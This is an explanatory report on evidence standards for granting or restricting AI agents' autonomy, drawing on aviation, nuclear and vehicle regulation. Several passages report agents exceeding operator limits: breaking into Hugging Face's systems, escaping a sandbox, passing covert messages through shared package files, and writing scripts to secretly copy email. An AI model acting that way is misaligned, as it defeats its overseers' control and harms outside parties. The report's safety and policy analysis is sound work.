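# Evidence standards for restricting added complexity or autonomy in AI systems

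## The decision and the terms it needs

Evidence standards for restricting AI systems are rules about what someone must show before giving a system more freedom or taking freedom away. They are needed when a developer or company proposes to give a system a stronger model, fewer human checks, or another tool, and when a system has just failed and someone must decide whether the failure justifies a limit. In both cases, the person deciding has incomplete evidence and must weigh the useful work a needless limit would lose against the serious harm a missing one could allow.

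A *restriction* is any limit on what a system may do, access or become, from a removed permission to a halted training run. A *gate* is a point at which a system may not gain more complexity or autonomy until someone has presented specified evidence. Regulators and manufacturers have used gates for decades with aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. The practice is still new for AI *agents*, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions such as running commands or sending email.

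The question became practical in 2026. Between May and September, the developers of leading models disclosed a series of events in which agents exceeded the limits their operators had approved, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026). In July, for instance, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had halted training of its models twice within three months. The second halt lasted 11 days, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*.

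### Capability, autonomy and complexity

"Giving a system more" can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them often has little bearing on the others.

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone uses it as effectively as possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an increase in capability. The company ran a new model, designed to work for long stretches, inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that is supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but the new one found a hole in the sandbox after an hour. It had been granted no extra freedom, so the difference came from the model itself. OpenAI attributes much of that difference to persistence, which is arguably a tendency rather than an ability, though a new model brings changes in both.

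*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person approving or watching each step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the oil company ExxonMobil that looks for gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses their causes and starts repair jobs. The agent can take a request to "find and fix data gaps" all the way to a finished repair by itself, but the company has a supervisor approve the consequential steps because an unchecked repair job can corrupt the data systems that depend on it. Removing the supervisor would add autonomy without changing the model or its tools. Scales of autonomy run from a system that only proposes an action to one that acts unwatched. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level scale for undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald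 and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

*Complexity* is the number of interacting parts in a system (models, tools, agents, monitors) and how tightly they depend on one another. In the ExxonMobil system, for example, a coordinating agent hands work to several specialised ones. Each specialist alone rates a three on the company's five-point capability scale, but the whole system rates a four because it can break a goal into parts and chain the results. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reviewer should rate the whole system and not its components. Extra agents also add ways to fail. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points to breakdowns in coordination and to small errors in one agent's output that spread as other agents build on them.

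Complexity can grow without anyone choosing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the months before the Hugging Face break-in, agents that the company meant to keep apart began leaving files for one another in a shared package manager, a service from which they could install software. The files served as messages between the separate runs, which therefore operated as one system.

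An AI system may be capable of a task without being allowed to do it autonomously, just as an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. ExxonMobil treats a second system this way. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year, and it can query databases, read engineering drawings and run equipment-sizing calculations. The company rates it as capable of acting under supervision but lets it only advise. Zheng and colleagues say this is because there is no independent source of truth to check its outputs against, and nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well.

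The opposite combination exists too. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, which is fairly harmless. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) are more worrying because they sent email, ran system commands and managed files on their own, but had no reliable way to recognise when a task was beyond them or when to hand it back to their owner.

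Researchers disagree somewhat about how separate autonomy is from capability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make independently of capability. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on autonomy. In their view, a system that can only recognise patterns when someone calls it should get no autonomy beyond that, and the organisation chooses a level at or below the ceiling. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Feng and colleagues are describing what a developer can configure, while Zheng and colleagues are describing what an organisation should allow. *Agents of Chaos* shows that people can give a system more autonomy than the ceiling allows.

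*Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A high score is evidence that an agent can do the work, but much weaker evidence that it will behave acceptably when nobody approves its actions. The sandbox case also shows that capability and permission are not fully separate, because a permission limits an agent only while the agent cannot get around it. A stronger model may therefore need its own gate even if nobody proposes to change its permissions.

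### An agent that maintains servers

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an agent maintains a company's servers. It installs updates, restarts services, clears full disks and moves databases, completing 1,000 tasks a day. A person approves each action before it happens. Someone at the company proposes dropping the approval, which would save $5 per task.

A destructive error costs 2 million dollars if the agent has full permissions and 2,000 dollars if it may take only reversible actions. The saving is 5,000 dollars a day, or about 1.8 million a year, so one error would cost more than a year's saving with full permissions and less than half a day's saving with reversible actions only.

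The company in the example can change the approval requirement and the agent's permissions separately. The approval requirement affects the agent's autonomy. Permissions are part of what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the *action space*, which consists of the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system and not on which tools it has. The company can therefore drop approval and narrow the permissions at the same time, which may well work better than either full freedom or full supervision. It could also install a stronger model, which would add capability, or a second agent that reviews the first one's commands. The reviewer might catch errors, but it would also add complexity because it is another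 part that can fail.

The term "reversible" needs care because undoing an action may not undo its effects. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes in a version-control system, where anyone can restore the earlier version, with an agent that issues control commands to a chemical process. Their own data-repair agent is harder to classify. They count the reversibility of its repairs among the reasons for letting it act at all, but they also warn that an unsupervised repair job can damage data further down the line without anyone noticing. Other systems may already have used the bad data by the time someone undoes the job. These remaining effects are why a reversible error in the server example still costs 2,000 dollars.

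The company does not know how often the agent makes a destructive error. Most of the argument about whether to drop approval is about what would count as knowing that rate well enough.

### Terms for the evidence

A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that people wrote. *Fixed code* is conventional software that gives the same output for the same input and state. A script that copies the company's files every night is fixed code; the language model that picks the server agent's next command is a learned system. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) note in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* that nobody programs in advance the path such an agent takes to its goal. Real agents combine learned systems and fixed code. The model sits inside a *harness*, the software that runs its loop of actions and executes its tools, and the check that refuses a command to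 delete a database can be fixed code even though the model that issued the command is not. A company may reasonably want different evidence for the check and for the model.

A *failure* is any case where a system does not do what it was supposed to do. Most failures are minor. For example, the server agent might restart the wrong service while nobody is using it, then restart the right one. An *incident* is an event in which a system did, or directly led to, something harmful or forbidden, such as deleting a customer database. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as when the agent proposes deleting the database and the approver refuses.

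OpenAI reports a real case that resembles the server example. The company was replaying earlier work sessions with new safeguards in place. In one session, when all its commands were hanging, a model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and never ran. OpenAI lists it among the actions the new safeguards missed and rates its severity as low. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but did not run them.

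The line between an incident and a near miss affects every later count. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) draws it strictly for loss of control, by which it means a breach of the operator's limits. An incident must meet three conditions: the agent takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Unsafe intentions do not count, nor do attempts that the system safely blocks. The rule is attractive because an auditor can apply it from records of what happened to the environment, without trusting the model's own account of its reasoning.

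The blocked attempts are still too informative to discard when deciding on a restriction, and it matters what blocked them. A refusal by the approver shows that a safeguard worked, while a timeout is just luck. In the server example, the company proposes to remove the approver, so every near miss that the approver catches today could become an incident once approval is gone.

*Exposure* is the amount of use (hours, miles, tasks, runs) in which failures could have occurred. It is the denominator of a failure rate. The server agent handles 30,000 tasks in 30 days, and one destructive error in 30,000 tasks is a rate 100 times lower than one in 300. Exposure is often hard to recover from published evidence. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, which examines 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations, notes that an incident report describes a single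 run, while a benchmark gives a rate at a fixed limit on the number of steps. The incident report therefore has no denominator, and the benchmark's denominator may not match how people will use the agent. The unit also matters, because a count of tasks treats a model that works for days the same as one that works for minutes, even though the first has many more chances to do something unwanted.

The remaining two terms come from law. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough, the one that wants to proceed or the one that wants to restrict. Soder and colleagues explain that in an ordinary negligence case the injured party carries the burden and must show that a lack of reasonable care caused the harm, although courts and legislators sometimes shift or ease the burden where the activity is risky or the facts are hard to prove. The *standard of proof*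 is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden.

Suppose that the server agent has a log of 30 days with no destructive error, and that everyone agrees the log is too short to settle anything. Approval stays if the burden of proof is on the manager who wants to drop it, but is dropped if the burden is on the engineer who objects. The standard of proof determines whether the log is too short in the first place. Thirty days without a destructive error might meet a low standard, while a high one might require a demonstrated upper limit on the rate of such errors.

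The company has to settle who must prove what before anyone looks at results, and it does better to set its gates before a dispute than during one. Next, it can ask how much failure-free use would support the claim it wants to make, and how much that answer changes because the agent is a learned system. It can then test whether dropping approval, or adding a part, is worth the risk. When something goes wrong, someone has to judge that single event, then count it with others to estimate a rate. Finally, the company has to choose a restriction that fits the evidence and say what further evidence would justify lifting it.

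## Deciding who must prove what

Most dangerous products are already covered by a rule about who carries the burden of proof. In the United States, before a company can sell an aircraft, run a nuclear reactor or market a new drug, it must satisfy a public authority that the product is safe enough. Companies can sell cars without this approval, and the authority must show that something is wrong with a car before it can force a recall.

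### Approval before sale and recall after it

To get a type certificate, which approves a new airliner's design, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets every applicable airworthiness rule, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. If the evidence on one rule is missing, the FAA can withhold the certificate without proving that the aircraft is dangerous. An applicant for a reactor licence must analyse how the plant would behave in accidents such as a loss of coolant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance" that running it will not endanger the public. A drug company must show that its drug is safe for the intended use and, since 1962, must also supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The applicant carries the burden of proof in all three cases, but the standard of proof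 differs, partly because a company can test a drug on thousands of patients, while nobody can run a thousand reactors to measure how often they melt down.

Under a 1966 statute, car manufacturers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves the models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a model violates a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, but if the manufacturer fights the order in court, the government has to prove its case. A federal appeals court made that easier in 1975, in a dispute about wheels on General Motors trucks. It held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering fault behind them. How many failures are significant depends partly on how much the part matters to safe driving. The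 government still lost a case in the 1980s, when it tried to make General Motors recall about 1.1 million cars. It argued that their rear wheels locked too early under braking, but the courts did not find the defect proved.

Approval systems tend to err by keeping good products out. This error is easy to overlook because people can see the patients an approved drug harms but can't identify most of those who died waiting for a drug still under review. Pharmacologists in the 1970s called this delay the "drug lag". Recall systems tend to err by leaving bad products in use, because the evidence for a recall comes mostly from failures customers have already experienced. Approval systems can also let bad products through. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

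A recall system is tolerable when early failures are small and frequent enough to learn from and the maker can still fix the product. It works badly when the first failure could be disastrous. A developer also knows far more about its model than a regulator does, so a rule that makes the regulator prove danger gives the developer a reason not to search thoroughly for it.

For the server agent, a recall system would mean dropping the human approver until someone can point to a destroyed database.

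### The break-even failure rate

The manager who wants to drop approval and the engineer who objects have less to fight about if they can agree on what the evidence should show. For the server agent, a short calculation gives a target. Let *p* be the chance per task that dropping approval lets through a destructive error, *L* the loss from such an error, and *B* the benefit per task. Over many tasks the company loses *p* × *L* per task on average and gains *B*. Dropping approval is worthwhile if

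*p* × *L* < *B*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/*L*.

The break-even failure rate is therefore *p\** = *B*/*L*.

With full permissions, *p\** is the 5-dollar saving divided by the 2-million-dollar loss, or 2.5 errors per million tasks. With reversible actions only, the loss is 2,000 dollars and *p\** is 2.5 errors per thousand tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, the company breaks even at one error every 400 days with full permissions, and at an average of 2.5 errors a day with reversible actions only. Reducing the loss by a factor of 1,000 raises the tolerable error rate by the same factor, so narrowing an agent's permissions will often be cheaper than proving it is reliable.

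The formula requires a value for *p*, and often nobody has one. Suppose the company is 99 percent sure that the agent makes one destructive error in 10 million tasks. It sees a 1 percent chance that the agent behaves differently when nobody checks its actions and makes one such error in a thousand tasks. The average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is about 10 errors per million tasks. With full permissions, that is an expected loss of about 20 dollars per task, four times the saving, even though the agent is almost certainly safe. If the doubt shrinks from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to about 2 dollars and the agent passes. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the size of a small doubt, and a log of supervised work provides very little evidence about it. When neither side can defend a number, the outcome depends on which side has the burden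 of proof.

Irreversible losses cause a different problem, because averaging over many tasks works only if the company survives to collect the later savings. If it has 1 million dollars in reserve, a single 2-million-dollar error bankrupts it, even if the average is favourable. Very large losses also make the break-even rate too low for testing to confirm. For a loss of 1 billion dollars, a saving of 5 dollars per task would justify one error in 200 million tasks, which the server agent would take about 550 years to complete. If the possible loss has no upper limit, *p\** falls to zero and no amount of evidence is enough.

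The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. If the database holds customers' records, the company may bear only 500,000 dollars of the 2-million-dollar loss. Its private break-even rate is then 10 per million, four times the rate that counts everyone's losses. Legal liability can move some of the loss back to the company. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation, though he does not think that liability alone can ensure safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this position and agrees with it, arguing that the incentives from liability are misaligned. One gap in liability is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Even full compensation would not show that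 the customers would have accepted the risk if asked.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known rule for deciding what to do when the probabilities are unknown. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions reverse the burden of proof, requiring whoever proposes an activity to show that it is harmless.

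Critics have mostly attacked the strong versions of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that they forbid every option, including the precaution itself, because holding a technology back carries risks too. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that people learn what is safe largely by trial and error, so demanding proof before any trial prevents them from gathering it. The principle is also vague about how plausible a threat has to be, which favors whoever can imagine the worst outcome. Nassim Taleb and colleagues replied in 2014 by limiting the principle to risks of ruin, meaning widespread and irreversible harm, and leaving everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This limit fits the weak point in the break-even formula fairly well, but someone still needs evidence to judge which technologies could cause ruin.

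Waiting can also lead to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), modelled American road deaths under different rules for admitting self-driving cars. One rule required the cars to be 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the others required them to be 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves varied assumptions such as how quickly the cars would spread and improve. In the long run, the 10 percent rule saved more lives in every combination they tried, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. Slightly safer cars prevent some crashes at once, and time on the road can help developers improve them sooner.

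The usual reply is that the model takes the cars' safety as given. A regulator cannot directly observe that a car is 10 percent safer and has to estimate its crash rate from a test record. If the fleet is 20 percent more dangerous than human drivers, early admission causes additional deaths from the first day, and how many depends on how quickly anyone notices. So the study supports the claim that waiting for near perfection is a harmful mistake when we know that a system is better than what it would replace. It gives much less guidance when the failure rate is disputed. For road crashes, averages are a sensible guide because crashes are separate events, and one crash does not stop the rest of the fleet from saving lives later.

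Even so, anyone who wants a restriction should have to account for its cost. Another month of approvals costs the server company $150,000. That may be worth paying to avoid a $2 million error, but only if the company learns something during the month that could change its decision.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same problem when they decide how much evidence they need before regulating AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. They are responding to politicians, investors and researchers. Governor Gavin Newsom insisted that regulation rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed the California safety bill SB 1047. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it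 adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors (2024) were more moderate, asking for a high standard of evidence where a policy is "highly committal".

Casper and colleagues argue that serious harm can occur without precedent. An engineered system can work for a long time, and each success looks like further evidence of safety, until it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and they write that this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. They also argue that the evidence depends on who produces it. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers tend to study what they can measure, and many benchmarks meant to test whether a model is harmless mostly reflect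 its general capability.

In 1965 a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI and invite the reader to guess which is which. The statements are uncomfortably similar, but by 1965 there was already strong evidence against smoking, and the industry's strategy was to cast doubt on it. The tobacco case is therefore a good argument for making companies disclose what they know. It is a weaker argument for restricting a system whose suspected danger nobody has yet observed, and Challenger is a better precedent for that.

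Supporters of evidence-based policy accept much of this history, and many of them want policy to produce evidence as well as rest on it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also favor if-then rules, which let people who disagree about whether a danger will appear agree in advance on what to do if it does. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals of their own, also meant to reveal risks. Both camps want rules that generate information, but they disagree about whether a government may impose a burdensome restriction before that information arrives.

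The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, while one that waits for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The break-even reasoning suggests that requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome measures would partly resolve this dilemma. A disclosure rule imposes a fairly small burden and a legislature can repeal it, so modest evidence should be enough. A halt to training is much more burdensome and needs stronger evidence, unless it guards against irreversible harm.

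### Where the burden lies for frontier AI

Developers of *frontier* models, the most capable ones, carry little formal burden of proof in the United States. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Signatories do not have to convince a regulator of anything before training or releasing a model. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

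State laws mostly require disclosure. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described California's SB 53, then still a bill, as requiring large developers to publish security policies, disclose risk analyses and report incidents, with possible fines for violations. These duties do not require a developer to show that its model is safe, and an honest but alarming risk analysis would presumably satisfy the duty to disclose. If harm follows, the state has to prove its case afterwards. California filed such a suit in November 2026, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the suit relies partly on the Hugging Face break-in.

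Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, defends disclosure as the right policy for its time. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could easily have missed the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. By June 2026 he thought there was enough evidence to go further, chiefly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how serious the risks to cybersecurity were. He proposed regulation modelled on the FAA, with compulsory testing and auditing and the power to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

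The draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers that October looks less like aircraft certification than this comparison suggests, and much more like a car recall. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models and submit to independent evaluation. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would take the case to a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. A developer with inconclusive evidence of safety could apparently go ahead under this bill, while an aircraft maker in the same position would be denied a certificate.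 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

The government can also restrict models without an AI statute. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 because of export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

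On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI both published proposals that would shift more of the burden to developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation but rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the principles in detail. Under the principle on testing and auditing, the authorities could stop a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society, so someone would still have to establish the risk. The stricter principle on pacing would require a model that reaches a given level of capability to meet the safety standard for that level. If it did not, the authorities could stop its training or deployment without having to show that harm was imminent.

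Another of the principles would postpone the question of proof by requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, regardless of test results. The regulator could extend the wait. The delay gives human researchers time to study the new model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough by then. Anthropic thereby accepts the burden of proof, but it also decides whether it has met that burden.

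OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a similar rule. A developer would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the company wants the criteria to focus on *monitorability*, or how well people can monitor a model's behaviour, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It wants the whole industry to share these standards because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

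Some politicians think no demonstration of safety should be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). If the ban is permanent, a developer can never meet the burden of proof, however good its safeguards become.

Both companies' proposals are clearer about who must prove something than about how well they must prove it. thezvi asks who would audit a developer's risk assessments and judge whether they are good enough, and worries that a developer could write one report for the law and work from another. OpenAI would define its thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company has published its own figures, but InfoCom reports that they come from internal code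 and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A developer with a finished model and a competitor close behind will set its own standard of proof until someone outside the company can check the measurement and decide what counts as "sufficient".

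## How engineering and AI developers set gates in advance

Aviation and nuclear regulators decide what evidence is sufficient before an applicant presents a finished product. Sometimes they set a maximum failure rate. When nobody can measure the failure rate, they set other requirements, which are probably more useful for AI than the well-known failure-rate limits.

### Severity and the allowed failure rate

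Section 25.1309 of the US aviation rules covers almost every system on an airliner, from stall warnings to fuel pumps. How often a system may fail depends on how much harm the failure would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the rule, gives this scale:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
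| Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic. When engineers chose it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs had to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million hours. The engineers assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each.

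No manufacturer can fly an aircraft long enough before approval to observe a rate that low, so applicants calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is invalid if a single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, can disable both computers. Partly for this reason, the rule also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines and says meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

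The manufacturer proposes the severity rating, which strongly affects how much analysis is required. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, as only "major" in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would counter the software within seconds, and it let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. A higher rating would have required much more analysis. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on how applicants document failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance follows that instruction.

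IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment in factories and chemical plants, sets reliability requirements by working backwards from a tolerable accident rate. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and the plant's owner will accept an explosion once in 5,000 years. The shutdown valve may then fail no more than once in 500 emergencies. This requires *safety integrity level* 2, which covers failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The highest level, 4, goes down to 1 in 100,000. For equipment that runs continuously, the standard uses failures per hour, and level 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

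These calculations suit valves and pumps, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software instead fails whenever it receives an input its developers handled wrongly, and nobody knows in advance how often that input will come.

### Rigour in place of a rate

The industry body RTCA published DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, in 2011, and the FAA accepts it. The standard sorts software by the worst failure it could contribute to, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). The level determines the objectives for the people who write and check the code: 71 for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E.

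The objectives are specific enough for an auditor to check. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For many of the Level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

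DO-178C states that a software level is not a failure rate and that engineers may not use it as one in their calculations. The FAA gives a similar reason for relying on *development assurance*, its term for evidence about how people built and checked a system. An advisory group had warned in 1998 that methods suited to simpler systems might not cover highly integrated ones that depend on software. For emergency lighting, the FAA similarly requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations because it cannot calculate the probabilities of all the ways an evacuation might unfold.

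The weakness of this approach is that a program can pass every check and still be dangerous if its specification is wrong. MCAS apparently worked as specified. There is also no proof that meeting 71 objectives limits failures to one in a billion hours, although certified software has a good record. But a manufacturer knows what it has to do, and an inspector can tell whether it has done it.

### Judging the change itself

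Reactor operators alter their plants constantly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not review every new pump. Under section 50.59 of its rules, an operator compares each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the accidents that the operator has already analysed. The current text, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lists eight effects that require NRC approval first. Four of them are "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the report covers. The operator also needs approval if the change could

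- cause a different type of accident from any in the report
- make important equipment malfunction with a different result
- alter or exceed a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the approved method of analysis.

If none of these applies, the operator may go ahead but must write down why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

A new type of accident triggers a review however unlikely it is. At the server company, engineers could reasonably change the order of the agent's updates without asking anyone. Giving the agent permission to delete backups would need approval, because the company's earlier analysis assumed that it could restore a lost database. The criterion on methods also stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more lenient calculation. An AI developer does much the same thing when it replaces a benchmark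 just as its model starts to fail it. But section 50.59 works only because each plant has a report to compare the change with, and few companies that use AI agents have written down which accidents they have considered.

When an operator does apply for a change to its licence, it can support the application with a risk calculation. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC sets limits on the added frequency of *core damage*, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel:

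- An increase below one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small, and the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total risk.
- For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator must show that the plant's total is below one in 10,000.
- The NRC would not normally consider an increase above one in 100,000.

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are 10 times lower. All the boundaries are "indicative", and applications close to them get a more thorough review.

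A limit on each change does not limit their combined risk. Twelve changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all count as very small, but together they would add more than one in 100,000. The guide therefore requires the NRC and operators to track cumulative changes. It also discourages operators from replacing a physical safeguard with a procedure for people to follow. For the server agent, the equivalent would be replacing the software block on deleting databases with an instruction to be careful.

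The NRC is bringing its two gates closer together. It already accepts a risk-based alternative to the section 50.59 criteria for some new reactor designs (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026 it proposed letting operators use core-damage figures to show that an increase is minimal, which would allow more changes without prior approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency aimed to issue a final rule around the end of the year.

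### Twin-engine airliners and freedom in steps

The closest engineering model for giving an AI agent more autonomy is probably ETOPS, the set of rules for flying twin-engine airliners far from an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains that an airline needs FAA authorisation for any route with a point more than 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, from an adequate airport. Engines need a better reliability record for routes with a longer *diversion time*, because the aircraft might have to fly for longer on its remaining engine.

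The FAA's aircraft certification rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, limits the rate at which engines shut down in flight. The rate is averaged over the past 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. It must not exceed 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that. At 120 minutes, a manufacturer whose rate is above 0.02 must also list the corrective actions that would bring it down to 0.02.

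A short calculation shows why these rates make sense. Let *λ* be the shutdown rate per engine-hour and *D* the diversion time in hours. In any hour, the chance that one of two engines shuts down is about 2*λ*, and the chance that the other one stops during the diversion is about *λD*. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both engines at a rate of about

2*λ*²*D* per flight hour.

| Diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines per billion flight hours |
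|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, before corrective actions | 0.05 | 10 |
| 120 minutes, after corrective actions | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The calculation overstates the risk by assuming that the aircraft is always at the farthest permitted point, but it also ignores the extra strain on the remaining engine. Even so, all the results except the first row are close to the one in a billion that section 25.1309 allows for a catastrophic failure.

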